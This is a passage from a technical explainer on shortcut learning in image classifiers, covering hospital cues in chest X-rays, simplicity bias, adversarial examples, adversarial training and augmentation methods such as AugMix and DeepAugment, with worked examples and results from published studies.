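There is also direct evidence that the patterns affect the network's answers. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed every positive contribution of the spurious patterns from the network used in the search, its AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The same correction helped other networks much less, perhaps because patterns found in one network only roughly match those in another. ConvNeXt-L's AUC, for example, rose from 0.803 to 0.819.

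### Frequency shortcuts

Some cues are hard for people to notice, unlike a feeder or a patch of graffiti. Mathematically, an image is a sum of wave patterns with different directions and widths. Broad waves carry gradual changes in brightness, and fine ones carry sharp detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for such sets of frequencies in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* They kept only a random selection of frequencies in a class's training images and recorded how well the network still recognised the images. They then searched within the best selections, in progressively smaller pieces, until about 5% of the frequencies remained. The search took about nine days for one network on ImageNet, whereas an earlier method that removed one frequency at a time would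 have taken almost a year.

The clearest case was the class "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when they contained only the selected frequencies, so the other frequencies had been making recognition harder. In every other class, the network recognised at most 90% of the filtered images. Strong frequency shortcuts were more common when the task had only ten classes. In that task, a ResNet-18 recognised 98% of the filtered Siamese cats and 90% of the filtered oxen.

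Networks were more accurate on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes in ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, where most of the texture survives. They were less accurate on those classes in the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues conclude that frequency shortcuts cause texture bias, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because classes with a distinctive texture may simply be easier to recognise in photographs and harder in drawings.

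The definition of a shortcut is also broad. The test measures how often a network recognises filtered images of the right class, but not how often it gives the same answer for filtered images of other classes. If removing most of the frequencies makes many things look like a mesh, a network could score well on window screens by answering "window screen" too often. A regular mesh is also a real property of a window screen, so although it may be a brittle feature, it is a much more reasonable cue than grass is for a watering can.

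### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

A cue's effect is easiest to measure if researchers can change how well it predicts the label while keeping everything else the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, where the cue was the hospital and the label was pneumonia. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

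A convolutional network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. On the mixed test from the two hospitals, a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. On each hospital's images alone, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of its success on the mixed test therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

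A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues then made five training sets, each with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The table shows the results, along with the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from the pneumonia rates.

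| Pneumonia rate (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals when the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis. As the hospital became more predictive, the network did better at the original hospitals, and the gap between its results there and in Indiana widened. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital because it helped predict the diagnosis.

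It is less certain how much the shortcut hurt the network's performance on patients elsewhere. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide, and those for the best and worst Indiana results in the table overlap. The network trained on all the available Mount Sinai and NIH images did slightly better in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. The shortcut clearly inflated the internal result, but combining hospitals may still have helped the network learn about lungs.

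A more extreme case arose in 2020, when researchers rushed to build networks that detect COVID-19. Many took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

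Heat maps suggested that the network relied on the left and right markers and the position of the shoulders, as well as on the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The odds the network gave for COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds.

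Collecting both groups from the same region did not solve the problem. A network trained only on the Spanish images did well on new images from that collection but badly on images from the first collection. Simpler networks did no better. DeGrave and colleagues add that a good result at another hospital doesn't prove that a network uses signs of disease, because some shortcuts work there too. For instance, if infected patients are more often X-rayed from the front at both hospitals, a network can use the direction of the X-ray beam.

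Later work suggests that careful data collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check covered only particular shortcuts, so the curated collections may still contain others. The problem also extends beyond COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

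### Why predictive shortcuts lower the training error

Training usually minimises the average error over the training images. If ℓ is the penalty for giving output *f*(*x*) when the label is *y*, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss *L* depends only on the outputs and the labels, so a background or hospital marker that improves the predictions lowers *L* just as a part of the object would.

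The pneumonia data show why a network may use a shortcut even if it has also learned the intended feature. The 34.2% rate at Mount Sinai corresponds to odds of about 0.52 (0.342 / 0.658), while the odds at NIH were about 0.012. Suppose two X-rays, one from each hospital, show equally suspicious lungs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia are the hospital's odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the lungs, so they are about 43 times higher for the Mount Sinai patient. Even a network that used all the evidence in the lungs would make better predictions for these two hospitals if it also took the hospital into account.

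Removing this kind of shortcut requires changing the training data. A bigger network or longer training will not help, because the best possible predictor for the original data uses the shortcut. In the balanced version of the X-ray experiment, knowing the hospital no longer helped, and the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals almost disappeared. Similarly, in experiments by Xiao and colleagues, training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

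### Why easy cues come first

Some shortcuts add no information beyond what the object already provides. Suppose every watering can in the training images stands on grass and has a long spout, while every teapot stands indoors and has a short one. Either the background or the spout is enough for a perfect score, so which one the network uses depends on how it learns rather than on the average error.

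Logistic regression, which adds up weighted cues to get a score, is the simplest model that shows this. Let *y* be +1 for a watering can and −1 for a teapot. The grass cue is large, with value 3*y*, because it fills much of the picture. The spout cue is small, with value *y*. The model computes *s* = *w*₁ · 3*y* + *w*₂ · *y* and answers "watering can" if *s* is positive. With the usual penalty ln(1 + e^(−*ys*)), one step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

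$$(w_1, w_2) \;\leftarrow\; (w_1, w_2) + \eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\,(3,\,1)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. The fraction is 1/2 at the start and shrinks as the model gets more confident. It is the same for both weights, so the weight for grass always grows three times as fast. The grass cue is also three times as large, which makes its contribution to the score 3 × 3 = 9 times that of the spout. With η = 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, training on watering cans and teapots goes like this (the contributions are for a watering can):

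| Stage | *w*₁ (grass) | *w*₂ (spout) | Grass contribution | Spout contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 step | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| After 2 steps | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| When the score reaches 5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

At a score of 5, the model is more than 99% confident. If someone photographs the watering cans indoors and the teapots on grass, the score for a watering can becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model gets every image wrong. Reversing the spouts instead would leave a score of 4, and every answer would still be right. Both cues predicted the training labels perfectly, but the model relies mostly on the larger cue.

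Learning the large cue also slows the learning of the small one. At a score of 5, the fraction in the update has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so each step changes the weights about 75 times less than the first one did. The spout's weight now grows slowly because the grass has already made the error small.

A large cue can win at first even if it is less reliable. Suppose the grass is right for only 95% of the images, while the spout is still always right. In the first step, the pull on the weight for grass is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7, compared with 1 for the spout, so their contributions are 8.1 to 1. The model misclassifies the 5% of images where the grass is misleading, although it could classify every image correctly using the spout alone. With enough further training, those mistakes would reduce the influence of the grass until the model got every image right. A network may never reach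 that point if it stops training early or has more difficulty extracting the spout.

### What happens in real networks?

Researchers distinguish a cue's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it, from its predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen trained networks on artificial images in which shape, colour and texture could predict the label. When two cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the one that a simple linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. Sometimes an easy cue suppressed a more reliable one that was harder to extract.

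*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) varied predictivity and availability separately in artificial data. Linear models relied on the more available cue only slightly more than they should have, which fits the example above, where a linear model would eventually correct its reliance on the grass. Adding a single hidden layer produced a clear preference for available cues, even when they were less predictive. The study also found that changing the availability of cues in more natural images could increase reliance on shortcuts.

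In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 with a car or a truck. Both halves predicted the label, but the networks learned to use only the digit, which was the simpler feature. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles made no difference. Shah and colleagues call this preference for simple features simplicity bias.

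Natural photographs rarely offer as clear a choice between cues as the stacked images, where the digit is far simpler than the truck and always predicts the label. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a weaker kind of shortcut in ImageNet, in which a network recognises hummingbirds correctly but also uses the feeder as evidence. Wang and colleagues found that CCT, a compact vision transformer, depended on frequency shortcuts in more classes than the other networks they tested. Yet it correctly classified 57.7% of ImageNet-C images, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 of similar ImageNet accuracy. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that learning an easy cue doesn't always stop a network from learning others.

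It is also uncertain how much of the preference comes from gradient descent. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Damien Teney and others, which found that even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions if they contain common components such as ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. The network's design may therefore favour simple cues before training begins, and gradient descent may then strengthen them.

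### When equally accurate networks use different cues

In the example with the watering cans, the weights started at zero. Real networks start with small random weights, and the starting point can affect which cue they use. Suppose the weight for the spout starts at 3 instead, a value exaggerated to make the effect easy to see. Gradient descent still changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. When the score for a watering can reaches 5, the grass contributes 1.8 and the spout 3.2. If the grass cue is now reversed, the score is −1.8 + 3.2 = 1.4, and the model is still right every time.

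Two models can score the same on every training image and every new image from the same source, even if one recognises all watering cans indoors and the other recognises none of them. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied much more under some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as pixelation.

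This experiment used full-sized networks and ImageNet itself, so it shows that underspecification also occurs outside toy problems. It doesn't show which cues the copies used differently. All 50 had the same architecture and training images, so they probably shared many shortcuts. If copies differ, a developer can test several on shifted images and keep the most robust one. That is less likely to work for the hospital cue in the pooled X-rays, because using that cue lowers the training error for every copy.

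## What do adversarial examples show about the features?

Adversarial examples show that networks rely partly on brittle features. These features predict the label in ordinary images, but tiny, computed changes to an image can reverse them. Some adversarial examples instead exploit flaws peculiar to one network. Training against adversarial changes makes networks more resistant to them but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

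### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet labelled altered photographs "ostrich", though they looked unchanged to a person. The typical change was less than two levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

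Random changes reduced accuracy far less than computed ones. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hard to read still left 51% correctly classified, while computed changes about 16 times smaller left none correctly classified.

Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on a separate set of images. In one test, 20% of the digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second, while stronger random noise fooled neither. This is evidence that adversarial examples are not only accidents of one network's training.

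### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that many small effects add up. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of an image's *n* numbers by a weight and adding the results. If every number changes by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, and the weights have average size *m*, the score falls by

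$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier's weights average 0.01 in size, and each number changes by 1/255 (a single brightness level) in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which turns a confident score of 5 into −0.9 and flips the answer. If the numbers instead go up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.015. The coordinated change also has less effect on images with fewer pixels, and with the same weights it moves the score by just 0.03 on a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels.

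Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because their components are chosen to be easy to train. An attack based on this assumption fooled GoogLeNet with a change of about one brightness level.

The linearity assumption is not literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path from an image to its adversarial version and found that networks were "unusually non-linear" in that direction, more so than in random ones. Small effects can still add up in a non-linear function, so this doesn't rule out the basic idea. But the linear account explains little about what the weights respond to.

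### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weights respond to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

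$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the relation survives the most harmful change δ from an allowed set Δ(*x*):

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, so it is a brittle feature as long as the allowed changes leave the object recognisable.

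Take watering cans (+1) and teapots (−1) again. Suppose one feature is the outline, which gives the right answer for 95% of images. The other is the sum of 10,000 faint, independent cues. Each cue averages 0.04 for watering cans and −0.04 for teapots, with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is right only 52% of the time. Now let an adversary shift every cue by up to 0.08, which is too little to affect the outline:

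| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst change | Accuracy | Accuracy after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% | 95% |
| Sum of the faint cues | 0.97 | −0.97 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

The faint cues are the better feature on ordinary images, so training that rewards only accuracy will favour them. After the shift, they mislead the network, because a watering can now has exactly the cues of an unaltered teapot.

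### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of training set to test whether real networks use such features. The first was meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the second-to-last layer of an attack-resistant network responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to alter the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

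Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method. But the robust features had to come from a network that had already learned them, so the experiment doesn't offer a way to avoid training against attacks.

The second kind of training set made only non-robust features useful. The researchers altered each image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then gave it that class as its label. A person would see a picture of a cat with the label "deer". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every cat became a deer, for example. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into broad classes:

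| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned from what people see in these pictures would label every new cat a deer and score close to 0%. The actual score of 43.7% must come largely from the tiny alterations, which carried enough information about real deer for the network to recognise deer in ordinary photographs.

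This proves that at least some adversarial changes contain features that help classify ordinary images. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on those features when the visible object indicates the same class. It also doesn't show that all adversarial examples exploit them, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

### Features or bugs?

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises six comments that the online journal *Distill* published on the paper. Two of the commenters were sceptical at first but replicated the experiments with mislabelled images.

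In the version with random labels, a small change to an image can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and a network could learn from that feature. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so part of the result with random labels probably comes from robust features. When a fixed rule assigned the new labels, the same kind of classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so that version is much stronger evidence for non-robust features.

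Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others, which had the same design and different random starting weights. He then repeated the experiment with a fixed rule for the labels:

| Changes used | Fool a newly trained network | Accuracy on clean images, correct labels | Accuracy on clean images, shifted labels |
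|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's changes, the new network learned to recognise the visible objects but gave them the wrong names. It learned nothing useful about the real classes from the changes, although they had fooled the original network almost every time. Even with the standard changes, the network in this test learned more from the visible objects than from the alterations. With a different limit on the size of the changes, it learned slightly more from the alterations (33.2%) than from the visible objects (27.3%). How much a network learns from non-robust features evidently depends on how researchers make the images.

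Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task that has no fragile features to learn. The images were all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for a single pass through the data was robust. Memorising wrong labels can therefore be enough to make a network vulnerable. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, but this experiment can't show how much they contribute to vulnerability there.

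Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples exploit bugs and others exploit non-robust features. They reply that fixing the bugs would still leave the non-robust features, and that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Other networks were not fooled by his changes to the images and learned nothing from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls blind spots in one set of weights "*adversarial bugs*".

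Another comment, Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a broader interpretation. It showed that networks can also learn about real classes from another network's ordinary mistakes, without any adversarial changes, because the wrong labels pass on what the first network learned. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their experiment passes on features in this way, and point out that it works even when the two networks have different designs. But Wallace's result means that learning from seemingly mislabelled images is less specific to adversarial examples than it first appears.

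It is also unclear how much the non-robust features differ from what people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a feature can be easy to reverse and still be meaningful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, which is a stricter test than sorting images into the original classes.

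### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training discourages non-robust features by changing the objective. Instead of the loss on each image as it is, the network minimises the loss after the most harmful allowed change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights and *L* for its loss. The inner step looks for the change that raises the current network's loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In practice, the search finds only an approximate worst case. The faint cues from the example above would no longer lower the loss, because the inner step would reverse them every time.

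Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. In early tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, in a simple setting, making a model resistant to attack lowers its ordinary accuracy. In the watering-can example, a network that has to withstand the shift must ignore the faint cues and rely on the outline, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls from almost 100% to 95%.

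*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this trade-off is avoidable for photographs, because images of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Human vision also suggests that the two can go together, since people don't notice adversarial changes. But current training methods may not find such a classifier, even if one exists.

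Robust ImageNet models have so far been less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same architecture, by an average of 8.5 points in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Individual robust models ranged from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Some of the ordinary scores came from older training recipes, so the true gap may be larger. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. For ImageNet, the attacks may change each colour value by at most 4/255, or four brightness levels. The 30 ImageNet models on the list averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack.

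The strongest models do better than the average. The table shows four that researchers trained for the same perturbation size, with results from a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Model | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (vision transformer) | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 71.0% | 42.2% |

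These figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are both on the RobustBench list, but their order is uncertain because the margin of error with 1,000 images is about three points either way. The table also doesn't show which architecture is best, because the models differ in size and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule. Even Swin-L misclassified more than a third of the images when each colour value could change by four levels.

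A model's measured accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a different attack.

### Do robust networks classify images as people do?

Tsipras and colleagues found that the features of robust networks tend to match human perception better than those of ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues tested how close this match is. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model matched an individual's choice about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority choice of the other people matched that individual's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time.

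The two models always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person and their average agreement had to be 50%. That makes the result less bad than it sounds. The test could have shown that one model was much closer to people than the others, but none was.

Results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because the researchers hadn't used those models to make the pictures. On average, these models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be difficult for robust models, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. However, a network can be robust to tiny changes and still place the boundary between two classes differently from people.

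### Do web-trained models resist attacks?

Web-trained models such as CLIP probably don't resist small image changes computed to fool them, unless they were trained on such changes. Using a faint pattern that helps match images with captions lowers CLIP's loss, as using one that helps predict labels does for a network trained on labels. Training on more images could reduce reliance on accidental patterns, but it would not remove non-robust features that are real properties of photographs. This is an inference from how the models learn, not a measurement of their accuracy under attack.

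A model can do well on corrupted images and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and about 22 billion images, including models trained with a CLIP-style objective. One of its tests, ImageNet-C, measures average performance rather than worst-case performance. If one in a thousand possible changes to each image causes an error, a model's average accuracy over those changes is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

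Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between effective robustness on new photographs and resistance to attack. A web-trained model could therefore do much better on sketches and unusual viewpoints but remain just as easy to fool with a computed change. The same concern applies to multimodal language models that process pictures with a CLIP-style encoder, because they receive the image only through the features the encoder has learned.

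## How much could be repaired by training on ImageNet alone?

Training on ImageNet alone could recover about half of the accuracy that ResNet-50 lost on corrupted images, but much less of what it lost on unfamiliar photographs. The most successful methods altered ImageNet's photographs during training and kept their labels. They also improved accuracy on art and on photographs with real blur, but hardly at all on ImageNet-A or on shopfronts in another country.

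### Repainting the photographs

One of these methods is training on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted copy of ImageNet that raised ResNet-50's shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues took its styles from a collection of 79,434 paintings.

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on the repainted images, while one trained on the repainted images reached 82.6% on ordinary ones. This comparison overstates the benefit of training on repainted images, because the second network started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Even so, it was about 10 points less accurate on ordinary photographs than a standard ResNet-50.

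Training on both sets together reduced top-1 accuracy on ImageNet much less, from 76.1% to 74.6%, and lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. Results improved for all 15 corruptions except brightness and zoom blur. The network trained only on repainted images handled most distortions better than a standard one but did worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain so much fine detail that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

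### AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used simple editing operations, such as rotating an image, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels. AugMix works as follows:

1. Make three altered copies of an image, each with one to three randomly chosen operations in a row.
2. Average the copies, using random weights.
3. Blend the average with the original image, again in random proportions.

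Averaging several short chains of operations varies an image while keeping the object recognisable, whereas one long chain can ruin it. The researchers left out noise, blur, contrast and other operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, so that the test corruptions would be new to the network.

AugMix also rewards the network for giving the same answer to different versions of an image. If *p*₀ contains the class probabilities for the original, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ those for two altered versions, the network minimises

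$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

The first term is the usual loss for the label *y*, and λ sets the weight of the second. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a network assigns "teapot" a probability of 90% for the original, 60% for one altered version and 30% for the other, and assigns the rest to "watering can". *M* is then 60% "teapot" and 40% "watering can", and the average divergence is about 0.14. The divergence would be 0 if all three predictions were the same.

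AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6% comes from a baseline trained for the AugMix paper, which did worse than the usual 76.7%. Tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images show how much each part of the method contributed. Random chains of operations reduced the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, mixing the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%.

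DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, produces stranger distortions. It passes each photograph through a network that normally outputs a similar image, such as one that sharpens low-resolution pictures, but damages the network at random, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the object, but with odd colours and textures. The researchers used two such networks to make two distorted copies of every ImageNet image, then trained on the copies together with the originals.

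The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, so lower is better throughout. Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7% | 58.7% | 63.9% | 97.8% |
| Stylised images added | 25.4% | 69.3% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 98.0% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 96.2% |
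| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 96.5% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 96.1% |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix worked best on every shifted test and left the error on clean images almost unchanged. A larger network also helped. ResNet-152 with standard training had the same mCE as ResNet-50 trained with stylised images, and almost the same error on ImageNet-R (58.7%).

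DeepAugment doesn't depend on what the image-to-image networks have learned. Replacing them with networks with random designs and weights gave an error of 57.6% on ImageNet-R, slightly lower than with the trained ones. The method seems to work because the distortions are varied and leave the object visible.

### Which gains carried over to real images?

Taori and colleagues found that most methods meant to make networks robust gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute this because, in their tests, every method that helped with ImageNet-C also helped with real blur, and several helped with the art in ImageNet-R.

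The two studies differ more in their interpretations than in their measurements. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix worked on ImageNet-R, where it scored 11.2 points higher than predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. They also require a method to improve accuracy over the same network without it, and the table shows a gain of 10.7 points. But they based their conclusion more on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames, where most such methods made little difference.

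Hendrycks and colleagues found similar limits in their own data. They trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A standard ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on new images from these countries and 56.7% on images from France. AugMix reduced the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%, so altering the texture of training images evidently doesn't teach a network what French shopfronts look like. In a test with photographs of clothes, changes in size, viewpoint and zoom lowered the accuracy of all the networks, and no method improved accuracy on the changed images much more than on familiar ones.

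Even where gains on simulated corruptions carried over to real photographs, they were smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the average error on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur by 20 percentage points, from 65% to 45%, but reduced the error on real blurry photographs by only 7 points.

### Did the training resemble the test?

One reason for such exaggeration is that altered training images can look like the test corruptions even when the operations have different names. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur. AugMix shifts images and averages the copies, and its second-largest gain was on motion blur.

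To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each alteration changes the features in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images. If *f*(*a*) is this average change for a training alteration *a*, and *f*(*c*) is the change for a test corruption *c*, the distance is

$$d = \min_{a}\; \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

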